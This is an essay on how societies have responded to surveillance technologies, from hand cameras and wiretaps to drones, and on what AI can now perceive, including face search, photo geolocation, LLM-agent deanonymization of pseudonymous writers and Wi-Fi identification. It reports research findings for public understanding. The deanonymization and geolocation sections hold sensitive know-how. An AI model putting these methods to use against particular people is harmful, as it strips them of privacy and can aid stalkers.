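Police fly drones far more often than zoning inspectors do. In 2018 Chula Vista, California, began sending drones from rooftops to emergency calls, and they often arrive before the officers. A pilot who can see that a reported gun is a cigarette lighter can tell officers before they arrive with weapons drawn, and sometimes no officer needs to go.

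The drones also film everything on the way. In 2024 *Wired* analysed nearly 10,000 of Chula Vista's flights and found that people in poorer areas had much more drone traffic overhead. The department replied that its drones go where people call for help, but for about one flight in ten the reporters found neither a stated purpose nor a related emergency call. The analysis was possible because Chula Vista publishes its flight paths, while many departments publish much less.

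More than a thousand American police forces now have drones. The FAA lets many of them fly beyond the pilot's sight, which ordinary pilots need a special waiver to do. More than a dozen states require a warrant for at least some police flights, but the exceptions can be large. Florida passed a strict warrant law in 2013, then amended it in 2021 so that police could watch crowds of 50 people or more without a warrant.

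In New York City, a private person needs a city permit to launch a drone almost anywhere, and risks a fine for flying without one. For the Labor Day weekend of 2023, however, the city's police announced that they would send drones to check on complaints about large parties in back gardens.

There is a case for treating police drone pilots differently from others, since they have training and a public duty. But the airspace rules are about who can fly safely, not whether an officer should be looking into a particular garden, which was the question in *McKelvey*.

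### When nobody can enforce the rules

All these controls depend on an authority that can punish the pilot or block the sale. In Ukraine, neither side has that power over the other. DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept buying its drones through other countries. Many of the attack drones now in use are simpler machines that workshops assemble from parts for a few hundred dollars each.

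The FAA requires drones to broadcast the pilot's position for safety, but at the front this can get the pilot killed. DJI had sold police forces and airports a receiver, AeroScope, that located DJI drones and their operators. Ukrainian officials accused Russia of using it to aim artillery at drone crews. Soldiers on both sides altered their drones' software to hide or falsify the signal.

Soldiers in the war in Ukraine rely on physical defences against drones. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. When jamming became effective, Russian and then Ukrainian crews began to fly drones controlled through a hair-thin optical fibre, ten kilometres long or more, which can't be jammed. Ukrainian crews have hung nets over long stretches of road near the front, some of them old fishing nets from Scandinavia and France. The nets can catch an attack drone before it reaches a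 truck, but they don't block a drone's camera. To avoid being seen, soldiers stay under trees or below ground, use covers that block their body heat, and wait for fog before they move.

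## Why different technologies met different responses

American law allows only police with a judge's order to wiretap, yet anyone may photograph a stranger in the street. Phone companies stopped people from casually listening to calls with radio scanners, but no company has done anything comparable about long camera lenses. The rules for police look just as uneven. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, points out that officers need a warrant to use a thermal camera to check whether a home's walls are hot, but not to fly over the home and photograph it.

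The table compares the six technologies under American law.

| Technology | First response | Response that lasted | Time between | Private people now | Police now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand camera | Bans at beaches and monuments, about 1890 | Norms, backed by lawsuits over advertising from 1903 | About 13 years | May photograph strangers in public, but not secretly in changing rooms | May photograph what is visible from a public place |
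| Telephoto lens | Court order against one photographer, 1971 | No clear winner | – | May photograph from public land, with some risk of a lawsuit | Need no warrant for most pictures from a plane; Alaska requires one for magnified pictures of a home |
| Wiretap | State bans, from 1862 for telegrams and 1895 for telephones | Centralized control, 1968 | 106 or 73 years | May not tap other people's calls | Need a judge's order |
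| Radio scanner | Ban on listening to cellular calls, 1986 | Hardening, in the 1990s and early 2000s | Roughly 10 to 15 years | May not listen to phone calls; may generally listen to unencrypted police radio | Need a judge's order to listen to calls |
| Thermal camera | Warrant rule for scans of homes, 2001 | The same rule | None | May own and use one, with few limits outside hunting | Need a warrant to scan a home |
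| Drone | State limits on drone photography, 2013 | Centralized control of flying, from 2015, though it is too early to be sure | 2 years | Must usually register, pass a test and broadcast their position | Need a warrant for some flights in some states |

The long delays had different causes. Wiretap bans failed for decades largely because the police who should have enforced them were tapping phones themselves. Cellular callers had to wait for protection until digital phones could encrypt speech cheaply. Responses came quickly where a court or agency already had the power to act. Judges had been applying the *Katz* test for 34 years when a case about thermal cameras reached them, and the FAA already regulated aircraft when people began to buy drones.

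### Whether a few firms can change the signal

The company that designed the signal carrying a phone call can replace it with a better one, but no company can do that with the light that reflects off a face or the heat that leaves a wall.

The six cases divide along this line. Wiretaps and scanners pick up calls, and companies eventually scrambled enough of them to stop casual listeners and frustrate many police wiretaps. The other four technologies pick up light or heat, and hardening did not become the main protection against any of them. A household can draw its curtains or plant a hedge, but it does so at its own expense and does not protect its neighbors.

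But a company that can change its signal may not want to. Telephone companies ran unprotected lines for most of a century, and cellular carriers replaced analog phones mainly to fit in more customers and stop fraud. Control over the signal therefore explains which technologies companies could counter this way much better than it explains when they did so.

Google moved location records onto users' phones, but one firm can change only how it handles its own records. Justice Samuel Alito thought the move had made *Chatrie* a poor case for the Supreme Court to hear, because a warrant served on Google would now produce nothing. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports his argument but points out that many other apps still collect their users' locations, including the one Starbucks uses to take coffee orders.

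Changing the sensor has worked less well than changing the signal it picks up. Encryption protects a call from every scanner, whoever made it. The shutter sound on Japanese phones does not address foreign phones or hidden cameras, and DJI removed the geofence from its drones when it no longer wanted one.

### Whether the sensor passes through a chokepoint

Both technologies that ended up under centralized control had a chokepoint. Wiretappers had to connect to the telephone company's network. Drone pilots needed airspace that a federal agency already governed, and most flew drones made by a single manufacturer.

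Some technologies had a chokepoint that nobody used to protect privacy. Eastman's factory handled most of the pictures taken with the first Kodak, yet nobody seems to have suggested that it should inspect them. Five companies now make most of the world's thermal cameras, but Americans can buy one without any check.

Timing matters too. A government that wants to control a device by restricting its manufacture has to act before most customers have bought it. The ban on making scanners that could pick up cellular calls came after millions of people had bought one. It was probably more effective against digital scanners, which were still rare.

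### Whether misuse is visible

People can enforce a norm only against behaviour they find out about. Bathers could enforce one against hand cameras because they could see the man with the Kodak. The ban on listening with scanners failed because nobody could tell who was listening. People usually notice a drone but can't find its pilot, which is why the FAA made drones broadcast the pilot's position.

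Wiretapping law worked better after 1968, even though taps were no easier to notice, because private detectives still needed customers and an advertisement for wiretapping could now also attract the police. Publication exposes misuse in a similar way. Abigail Roberson didn't have to catch anyone with a camera, because a flour company had put her face on its advertisements.

Norms and lawsuits therefore work best against people who sell or publish what they have found out. Someone who listens in on calls for fun, or photographs a neighbour through a window and keeps the pictures, may never be caught. How visible a technology's use is can be a good guide to where norms will fail, but not to what will replace them. Thermal cameras, for example, are silent and work in the dark, yet private owners still face few rules, mostly because the cameras reveal so little about anyone indoors.

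### Whether many people benefit

Sensors that many people enjoy or depend on are hard to ban. Cameras spread to millions of families, and legislators restricted particular uses but not the device itself. Thermal cameras have fewer owners, but almost everyone benefits when firefighters use them to find people in smoke. Private wiretaps served mainly jealous spouses and dishonest companies, so Congress could outlaw them without upsetting many voters.

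The other three cases fit less well. Listening to scanners was a popular hobby, but Congress restricted them. Few people owned a 600 mm lens in the 1970s, but no legislature seriously considered a ban. Drones are useful to farmers, surveyors and search teams, but their owners face more rules than owners of any other camera.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate here. If nobody bans a device, people have time to find new uses for it, and its benefits are already widespread by the time anyone asks about them. Of the five factors, this one adds the least to the explanation.

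### What the state wants

Governments have reserved for themselves the kinds of sensing they wanted to use and acted firmly against the kinds that threatened them. In 1968 Congress gave police a lawful way to tap phones while banning almost everyone else from doing so. Governments restricted exports of thermal cameras because enemy soldiers might use them, and police encrypted their radios to stop others listening in. Drones are both useful and threatening to governments, which now regulate private pilots closely while giving police more freedom to fly.

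The state's interests are probably the best single predictor of centralized control, but they predict less well if we treat the state as a single actor. For example, police wanted to scan houses with thermal cameras, and the Supreme Court made them get a warrant. Politicians can also be slow to protect themselves. Even after a couple with a scanner recorded the Speaker of the House, the Senate never passed the tougher scanner law that the House wanted.

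### A rough pattern and an objection to it

The cases suggest that hardening succeeds when companies control the signal and have their own reasons to improve it. Centralized control succeeds when people can use the sensor only by going through a chokepoint and the state wants the sensor or fears it. Societies leave most other private sensing to norms, which work where people discover misuse. Courts separately restrain police use of sensors, though they sometimes act late.

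Jones (2017) objects to such explanations in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, arguing that if a device's features determined the law, the same device would have led to similar laws everywhere, and it did not. French courts were protecting people's control over pictures of themselves long before the Kodak. In 1867 the novelist Alexandre Dumas sued a photographer over embarrassing pictures of himself with his mistress. Dumas admitted he had sold the rights, but the court held that a person who had agreed to exposure could still withdraw consent to protect his dignity. British judges instead asked whether the photographer had broken a confidence.

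Differences between countries are a serious objection to any claim that a device's technical features alone determine the response to it. They are a weaker objection to explanations based on institutions, such as who owns the network and what the police want, because these can also differ from one country to another. The national differences are limited, too. France, Germany and the United States disagree about publishing a stranger's portrait, but none of them banned the camera. Technology seems to have ruled out some responses, and each country's politics and legal traditions influenced the choice among the rest.

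### Whether courts restore an old balance

Kerr explains the rules on police differently, arguing that judges try to keep police power roughly constant, a process called equilibrium-adjustment. In this account, judges strengthen Fourth Amendment protections when a new tool makes evidence much easier to get, and loosen them when a new tool helps criminals hide.

To show how it works, Kerr imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither police nor criminals have any tools. An officer could follow a suspect along the road but could not learn what was happening in a house without going inside. Radio beepers upset this balance. In 1983 the Supreme Court let police use a beeper to follow a car on public roads without a warrant. A year later it required a warrant to track a beeper inside a home. Together, the rulings left police without a warrant knowing about as much as an officer on foot would have known,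 which explains the seemingly absurd requirement that they switch the beeper off at the front door.

The theory also offers a reason why police may photograph a garden from a plane but not scan the house for heat. A fence is a tool that hides what anyone could have seen in Year Zero, so flying over it restores a view police would have had then. A thermal camera gives them a power they did not have in Year Zero.

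Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, doubts that the cases fit so well. In the eighteenth century, heat came from fires, and anyone on the road could guess from the smoke which part of a house was warm. On this reasoning, a court that wanted to restore the old balance should have let police use the thermal camera. Slobogin also complains that judges can reach whatever result they like by choosing different starting points.

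Kerr replied in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (2012) that the starting point need not be the eighteenth century, only some time before the new technology. He gave the example of the GPS case *Jones*, in which Justice Antonin Scalia wanted to preserve the privacy of 1791 and Alito that of "the pre-computer age", but both wanted to stop technology from eroding it. Kerr conceded that the theory frames the debate in hard cases without settling who should win.

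*Chatrie* shows how much this concession matters. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* places the ruling in a line of decisions that updated the Fourth Amendment for new technology, much as Kerr's theory would suggest. But Kerr had supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), arguing that obtaining the records was likely not a search of Chatrie's papers. After the government lost, he called the decision "surprising" in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, and said that people might now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes. Such a result would be hard to describe as restoring an old balance.

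The theory is therefore better at describing how judges argue than at predicting what they will decide. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes Kerr's stronger claim that equilibrium-adjustment is now the Supreme Court's "adopted methodology". Even if that is right, the theory covers only the last column of the table and doesn't explain why a private person may own a thermal camera but not tap a phone.

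### Waiting for customs to settle

Kerr also advises the Supreme Court to wait until a technology and its uses have stabilised, because early rules are likely to be wrong. Matthew Tokson and Ari Waldman disagree in *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law*, arguing that judges are wrong to build rules on customs that seem settled and to wait when customs seem unsettled, because customs never quite stop changing. Law also helps to change them. Early restrictions on smoking, for example, made smoking less acceptable, which made stricter laws possible.

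Waiting also leaves police free to use a new tool. Tokson and Waldman add that equipment installed for one purpose can later serve another, as when cities use traffic cameras to watch protesters. They suggest giving less weight to precedent when a technology is changing quickly, so that judges can rule early and correct themselves later.

The thermal camera offers some support to both sides. The Supreme Court ruled early, and its warrant requirement has lasted 25 years, but its phrase about devices in general public use depended on a guess about the market and has aged badly. By contrast, the Court took 39 years to abandon *Olmstead*. Until then, people had no constitutional protection against wiretaps, though Congress passed a weak law in the meantime.

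Tokson and Waldman's account is less convincing about companies. They expect companies that profit from data to push customs towards more surveillance. Google's prompts to switch on location history fit this expectation, but its later decision to give up its central store of records does not, and neither does WhatsApp's encryption. A theory of how companies affect customs needs to explain why commercial interests have sometimes favoured privacy as well as surveillance.

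### Whether technology mostly protects privacy

Simmons thinks scholars worry too much about police technology because they overlook how much ordinary technology helps people hide what they do. Someone who wanted to buy an embarrassing book or print a pamphlet once had to visit a shop, but can now do it at home. People can keep a diary on a small, password-protected drive. Simmons argues that many police tools are responses to this new secrecy. Danny Kyllo would once have had to grow his marijuana in a field, where an officer could walk up and look at it. Powerful lamps let him grow it indoors, and the police responded by using a thermal camera.

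This explains the wiretap fairly well, because the telephone created a new kind of private conversation before police learned to listen to it. But Simmons makes an exception for tools that let police detect what nobody could detect before, such as a microphone hidden in a bedroom. These tools, whose effect on privacy Simmons calls "unambiguously negative", include much of the technology that people worry about.

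Simmons also writes mostly about the police, and the argument works poorly for private watchers. A woman photographed on a beach in 1890 had gained no new way to hide from the man with the Kodak. The Foster family likewise lost privacy when a neighbour photographed them through their windows with a long lens, and they gained nothing in return.

### Panic, or wearing people down

Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn think the main problem is the alarm. In *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, they argue that the public trusts a new technology until campaigners warn about it. Newspapers and politicians then spread the fear, which fades as people use the product, until nearly everyone stops worrying. They say the predicted harms routinely fail to appear, while the panic does damage by delaying useful products. One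 of their examples is Google Glass, an early pair of camera glasses, which seven in ten consumers said privacy concerns would keep them from using.

The first Kodaks fit this account quite well. The wiretap doesn't, because worry about it lasted for more than a century and many of the feared abuses were real. The danger of scanners picking up cellular calls faded after the phones changed, so the calm that followed does not show that the earlier warnings were exaggerated. Henwood (2015), in *Panic in Privacy City* on the blog of New Zealand's privacy regulator, argues more generally that warnings lead companies and governments to add safeguards, which help the fear to fade.

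Castro and McQuinn come close to admitting this. Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015) quotes their statement that "social norms dissuade many practices that are feasible but undesirable." But people have to object to a practice before a norm can discourage it, and some of those objections will look like panic at the time. Adam Thierer, who wrote the article, is sympathetic to the theory but faults the report for not specifying which harms would be serious enough to justify alarm.

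According to ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015), Castro urged privacy groups at the report's launch to focus on harms that had already happened. This is reasonable advice when harms are easy to see, but it would have been poor advice about scanners, since hardly any of the people whose calls strangers overheard ever found out. The panellists also agreed that government surveillance deserves more care than commercial products do, though *Chatrie* shows how easily a commercial product can become a police tool.

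Woodrow Hartzog, Evan Selinger and Johanna Gunawan also see that alarm fades, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They call small intrusions "privacy nicks", after the phrase "death by a thousand cuts". A doorbell camera does little immediate harm, so the law does not address it, and people get used to it and find the next device less strange. Because American law often bases privacy protection on what people expect, each intrusion they tolerate weakens their protection against the next one. The three therefore count acceptance as part of the harm, and they propose banning some tools outright instead of asking whether people mind.

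The wording of *Kyllo* shows the danger of a legal test that depends on expectations. But people haven't always become more tolerant as sensing technologies have spread. Rules on secret photography in changing rooms and up women's skirts became stricter when almost everyone carried a camera. The Supreme Court tightened its rules on location data after hundreds of millions of people had agreed to share theirs.

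Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan could answer that these were large intrusions, which they call "chops" and which the law does sometimes notice. But chops are hard to tell from smaller "nicks" in advance. One of their signs of a chop is a big fall in the cost of watching people. By that measure the Brownie, which cost a twenty-fifth as much as the first Kodak, should have been a chop, yet it was one of the devices people accepted most readily. Without a firmer test, we risk calling an intrusion a nick just because people came to tolerate it.

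### X-rays, NightShot and Bluetooth trackers

Three technologies outside the original six give the pattern a modest test.

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and within weeks people feared for their modesty. In February 1896 *The Electrical Age*, a trade journal that Jones quotes, reported one writer's fear of an "X-ray Kodak fiend" who would spy on families through brick walls. Three days later the New York Post described an Italian professor's instrument for seeing through whatever the rays could penetrate. In March, the Punch cartoon *The March of Science* showed a lodger using the rays to photograph his sitting-room door. A London firm reportedly advertised X-ray-proof underwear, though retellings may have exaggerated the story.

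X-ray-proof underwear was unnecessary, because nobody could use X-rays to see through ordinary underwear in the way people imagined. The images showed mostly bones. The photographer also had to place the subject between the tube and a photographic plate, usually for minutes, so nobody could take an X-ray secretly from across the street.

Meanwhile, doctors found good uses for X-rays. Tufts Now's *X-Ray Vision* (2012) dates the first American medical image to 3 February 1896, when an astronomer at Dartmouth College photographed a boy's broken wrist. By that summer, a man was demonstrating X-rays for hours at a time in Bloomingdale's department store. The real danger, radiation, received little attention at first, and *Elizabeth Fleischman-Aschheim* describes early use as largely unrestricted.

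This case best supports Castro and McQuinn, since the fear faded without any effective response. It also reveals a gap in the five factors, which rest on the assumption that the sensor can do what people fear. A later case fits the pattern much better. More than a century afterward, some American airport scanners did use X-rays to show passengers' bodies under their clothes. The scanners had one main buyer, the federal government, and in 2012 Congress told it to use software that displayed only a generic outline. The following year, the government removed the machines that could not comply.

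Sony's NightShot camcorder, from 1998, could film through some thin fabrics, including swimwear, though not very well. This worked in bright sunlight with a filter added to block visible light. Camera sensors can detect infrared light just beyond the red end of the spectrum. Most cameras have a built-in filter that blocks it, but NightShot moved that filter aside so that people could film in the dark. After press reports that the camcorder could film through clothing, Sony stopped shipments and changed the design so that NightShot gave a washed-out picture in daylight.

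Sony alone controlled the night vision feature in its camcorders, and it restricted the feature's use in daylight without a new law. The change barely affected customers, because few of them had a legitimate reason to use night vision in daylight. But Sony had already sold several hundred thousand of the older camcorders and could not alter them remotely. The phone maker OnePlus had an easier time in 2020, when people noticed that one of its cameras could see through thin plastic and some clothes, because it could restrict the feature with a software update.

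Bluetooth trackers are the most useful of the three cases because people did misuse them. Apple's AirTag went on sale in April 2021 for $29. It broadcasts an identifier, and any iPhone nearby sends its own position to Apple's network, where the tag's owner can look it up, so the tag needs no satellite receiver. This helps people find lost suitcases, but stalkers soon found that they could hide a tag in a woman's bag or car.

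An AirTag's signal passes through a network that one company, Apple, runs, so we would expect hardening from the pattern, and that happened. An iPhone could warn its owner if someone else's AirTag seemed to be travelling with them. Android users at first got no such warning. From December 2021 they could install an app, but had to search for tags themselves. In May 2024 Apple and Google introduced automatic alerts on both kinds of phone under a shared standard, and several other tracker makers agreed to support the standard.

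These alerts tell victims about the tracking but do not block it. Victims can then remove the tag or call the police. Engineers could therefore add visibility to the system, although the five factors treat it as a property of the technology. A stalker can still silence a tag by removing its speaker, or avoid the scan by buying a GPS tracker that uses the mobile network. Alerts can also warn a thief that a stolen bicycle has a tag in it. For that reason, Tile, an older brand, decided in 2023 to let customers hide their tags from its scanning tool if they proved their identity and accepted a $1 million penalty for stalking.

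### How much six cases can prove

The five factors come from the same six cases they are meant to explain, so their fit is unsurprising. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of those combinations, so someone else could probably find another five factors that fit just as well. The three extra cases help only a little, because their outcomes were also known in advance and the X-ray case revealed a missing condition.

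The cases are also not independent. Wiretaps and scanners involved the same telephone companies and the same federal law. Judges ruling on thermal cameras looked to earlier cases about telephones and planes. An early decision or mistake could therefore affect the responses to several technologies in the table.

Most of the evidence is also American. The First Amendment makes it unusually hard for American legislators to restrict photography in public, and the Fourth Amendment is why the rules for police and private people are so separate. A history that began with France or Japan might emphasize consent or agreements among manufacturers much more.

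Finally, all six technologies caused enough trouble to leave court cases, statutes or newspaper stories. Binoculars, baby monitors and pocket tape recorders also let people watch or listen to others cheaply, but they attracted far less attention. A fair test would include many such devices and score each on the five factors before anyone looked up how people had responded to it.

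## What AI can now perceive, and how well people can hide from it

The Kodak, the wiretap and the drone each let people collect pictures or sounds that had been hard to collect. AI perception often relies on existing devices, drawing facts such as a person's name or whereabouts from the photographs, text and radio signals they already produce. It can also use files that are decades old.

Face recognition software can now match some photographs that it could not match a decade ago. Patrick Grother tests such software at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency. His *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives results for two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart for Beatles album covers. Two programs from 2014 failed to match them. One gave them a score so low that 48 percent of pairs of strangers would score at least as high. Programs from 2024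 and 2025 matched the same photographs, with scores that fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would reach.

Someone who posts a photograph can't know what it will reveal, because that depends on software nobody has written yet. AI also makes it much less work to go through what other devices have collected. This weakens practical obscurity, the protection people have when facts about them are not secret but take too much work to find or link.

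### How face matching works

Face recognition software first finds the face in a picture and adjusts it to a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers called a template. The network is trained to produce similar templates for different pictures of one person and dissimilar templates for pictures of different people. The software calculates a similarity score for two templates and treats the faces as the same person if the score is above a threshold, which the system's owner chooses. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

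A phone that unlocks by face recognition compares the face in front of it with its owner's. A search compares one face with a gallery of many, which might hold mugshots, passport photographs or pictures copied from the web. Even if the search doesn't return a name, a match with a wedding photograph or a picture on a company's website may be enough to work out who someone is.

Police often set no threshold and instead have an officer review a list of the most similar faces. Such a search always returns somebody, even if the person they want is not in the gallery.

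### Rare errors in large galleries

An error rate that is harmless on a phone can cause trouble in a search. Apple says that a random stranger has less than about one chance in a million of unlocking someone's phone with Face ID. Suppose a search has the same false match rate, and the person in the picture is not in the gallery:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the false match rate and N is the number of faces in the gallery. If p is one in a million and N is one million, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the owner would need a false match rate of about one in 100 million.

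Many searches of a small gallery can also produce false matches. A shop that compares 1,000 customers a day with a watchlist of 1,000 people also makes a million comparisons, so at the same false-match rate it has a 63 percent chance each day of at least one false match. A slide published by ICAO (2024), the United Nations aviation agency, quotes the US Federal Trade Commission's finding that the system used by Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, "generated thousands of false-positive matches".

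The formula wrongly treats every pair of strangers as equally easy to tell apart. Identical twins, who make up about 0.7 percent of Americans, often match. Error rates also differ between populations. Grother reported that one algorithm, comparing men aged 20 to 35 at a fixed threshold, falsely matched two men from Eastern Europe about once in 24,000 comparisons and two from West Africa about once in 1,550, or about 15 times as often. Very small images also cause false matches. Grother's example was 32 by 24 pixels, not much bigger than the 20-pixel face that an ordinary lens records from 100 metres away.

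Human reviewers are supposed to catch these mistakes, but to do so they must reject a face that the software chose because it resembles the person being sought. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews research showing that larger galleries are more likely to contain a strong lookalike. In *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation*, a summary of Grother's session, Liguori (2026) lists wrongful arrests among the remaining problems and adds that people are worse than algorithms at matching faces.

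### How well face search works in 2026

Software companies submit their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on photographs the companies have never seen. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, says that in the latest results, from August, it came first in every type of mugshot search, including one of a gallery of 12 million people. It also says it has cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. Its announcement gives no error rates, so readers can't tell from it how many mistakes remain.

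Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports on an earlier round, with searches from March 2025 that compared poor webcam pictures with 1.6 million good mugshots. The algorithm in eleventh place ranked the right person first 99.93 percent of the time, or about one miss in 1,400 searches. All of these searches were for people whose mugshots were in the gallery.

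Searches with good photographs were already very accurate in 2020, when NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* reported that the best algorithms missed close to 0.1 percent of people in a gallery of 12 million mugshots. Algorithms have had less room to improve since then, and the ranking changes slowly. In February 2026, an algorithm submitted at the end of 2024 still had the lowest miss rate in several categories, according to Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*.

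Newer software helps most with difficult photographs. ROC (2024), an American supplier, reported that several algorithms were about 95 percent accurate at matching a side view of a face to one of 1.6 million people. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They found him from a picture in shadow, a driving licence from 2021 and a full side view. In an earlier version of the demonstration, sunglasses did not hide him either. But the algorithms missed him completely in one picture, and in another only one algorithm listed him, in 15th place. These pictures are all of one man, so they don't show how often such searches succeed.

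Grother says face search succeeds every time if the software is recent, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is not too old, nobody has altered the search picture, and its angle, lighting and sharpness are within limits. A police booking room or an airport kiosk can usually meet these conditions, but a camera above a street often can't. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) explains that NIST tests video of people who are not cooperating separately. The near-perfect scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a passer-by's camera would identify a stranger. They are more relevant to social media, where people post clear, front-facing pictures of themselves.

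### Where a photograph was taken

AI models can also use what is visible in a photograph, such as road markings, plants, buildings and the language on signs, to work out where it was taken. Removing the location data that a phone stores in the file does not prevent this.

Researchers test how well AI can locate photographs by using pictures whose locations they already know. Specialised location programs learn from a large collection of reference photographs, or search it for similar ones. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in four of the five test sets it checked, between 56 and 98 percent of the test pictures came from photographers who also had pictures in the reference collection. This is a serious flaw, because a program could recognise a photographer's camera and habits and guess that the new picture came from the same area as the earlier ones.

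Jiang and colleagues rebuilt one set of street pictures so that no photographer had work in both the reference pictures and the test pictures. The best specialised program then named the right country for 47 percent of the test pictures, down from 73 percent. Removing the same number of reference pictures at random made almost no difference, so the drop came from separating the photographers.

General-purpose AI models do not use the reference collections, so their scores stayed the same and they moved to the top of the ranking. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right country for 66 percent of a sample of the street pictures, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 58 percent. On a set of holiday and family pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, they placed 24 and 17 percent within a kilometre of the true location. These figures could still be somewhat too high, because the companies don't disclose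 their training data, which may include public Flickr pictures. The new ranking is bad for privacy because anyone can use a general-purpose model without building a specialised program.

How accurately a model can locate a photo depends heavily on the photo. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) used 500 scenes from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Google Street View image was taken. Three of the world's best players named the right country 90 to 97 percent of the time, and leading models from 2025 did so 88 to 91 percent of the time. Small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, were right 58 to 69 percent of the time. Street View images are sharp, taken in daylight and full of roads, so a picture of someone's kitchen would be much harder to locate.

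The models were worse than the players at explaining their answers. They tended to guess first and then justify the guess, sometimes with details that were not in the picture. A journalist or a court could not rely on such an explanation to check a location, but a stalker does not need one, because they can go there and look.

### Linking anonymous writing to a person

People who write under a pseudonym often reveal their job, their city and their hobbies over the years. Most of them were protected because a skilled investigator needed hours to put these details together. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can do this work. Deanonymization means linking an unnamed or pseudonymous record to a real person.

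Researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person. It named 226 of them (67 percent) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. When it gave a name, it was right 90 percent of the time.

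Each attempt cost $1 to $4. Bankston and Soltani estimated that an hour of an FBI agent's time cost $50, so even an investigator who needed only an hour would cost at least 12 times as much as the AI, enough to pass their tenfold test.

In a larger experiment, an AI system tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, it found 45 percent of the people. The researchers also adapted an older statistical method, once used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings, which found 0.1 percent. The task gets harder only gradually as the number of accounts grows. When set so that 90 percent of its answers were right, the AI system found 68 percent of the people among 1,000 accounts and 55 percent among 89,000.

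The system could also link a person's writing within a single website. The researchers split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, left out a year in between, and mixed the later parts with those of 5,000 other people. The system matched the earlier part to the later one for a third of the users, and 99 percent of its matches were right. People who abandon an account and open a new one may therefore be easy to follow.

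It did much worse when it had little information. One test used only what people had written about films. With 90 percent of its matches correct, it linked 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more films in both.

These tests probably make the system look better than it would be against careful people. Someone who links a Hacker News account to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide, and two parts of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. In most of the tests, every person also had a match to find. In real life many do not, which makes wrong answers more common:

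share of answers that are right = πH ÷ (πH + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match among the candidates. H is how often the system finds that match, W is how often it picks a wrong one instead, and F is how often it names somebody when there is no match. Suppose a hypothetical system has an H of 50 percent and a W and F of 1 percent each. If half the people have a match, 96 percent of the names it gives are right. If only one in 100 does, that share drops to 33 percent, even though H, W and F are the same.

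An attacker can reduce false matches by accepting only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find about 9 percent of the people with matches, and 90 percent of its answers would be right. Most people would stay hidden, but no one could know in advance whether they would be among the 9 percent.

One experiment used people who really were meant to be anonymous. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, and the agent tried to identify 33 who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged that it got nine right and two wrong, and it gave no answer for the other 22. Nobody could fully confirm the nine, but this small test is closer to real conditions than the larger ones.

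### Recognising people by Wi-Fi

A person walking through a room disturbs its Wi-Fi signals because the body absorbs and reflects radio waves. Software can detect these disturbances without a camera, in the dark and through many interior walls. Some home routers already use this method as a motion alarm.

Identifying the person is harder, but it has worked in laboratories. In 2025 researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany identified 197 volunteers with almost perfect accuracy. They used the normally unencrypted reports that phones and laptops send a router to help it aim its signal. The same year, a team at Sapienza University in Rome reported 95.5 percent accuracy, but on a standard set of recordings of only 14 people.

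The software in such studies learns from recordings of people walking in a controlled space, and then recognises them in more recordings of the same kind. An ordinary home is less controlled, because furniture gets moved and there may be pets and several people in it at once. Systems that estimate body positions from Wi-Fi have lost accuracy when researchers moved them to a new room. Nobody seems to have shown that Wi-Fi can reliably identify people from a large population as they go about their day.

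There is also no Wi-Fi equivalent of a mugshot gallery or a LinkedIn page, which match faces to names, so someone who wants to recognise a neighbour this way first needs recordings they know are of the neighbour. For now, Wi-Fi is much better at showing that somebody is at home than at showing who it is. Whether somebody is at home would still interest a burglar, and it is the kind of detail the Supreme Court protected from police in *Kyllo*.

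### Reading emotions

Companies also sell software that is supposed to read emotions from faces, but their claims go well beyond the evidence. A 2019 review of research on facial expressions by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues found that when people are angry, they scowl only about 30 percent of the time, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating or having a stomach ache. Software may therefore detect a scowl very accurately without revealing whether the person is angry.

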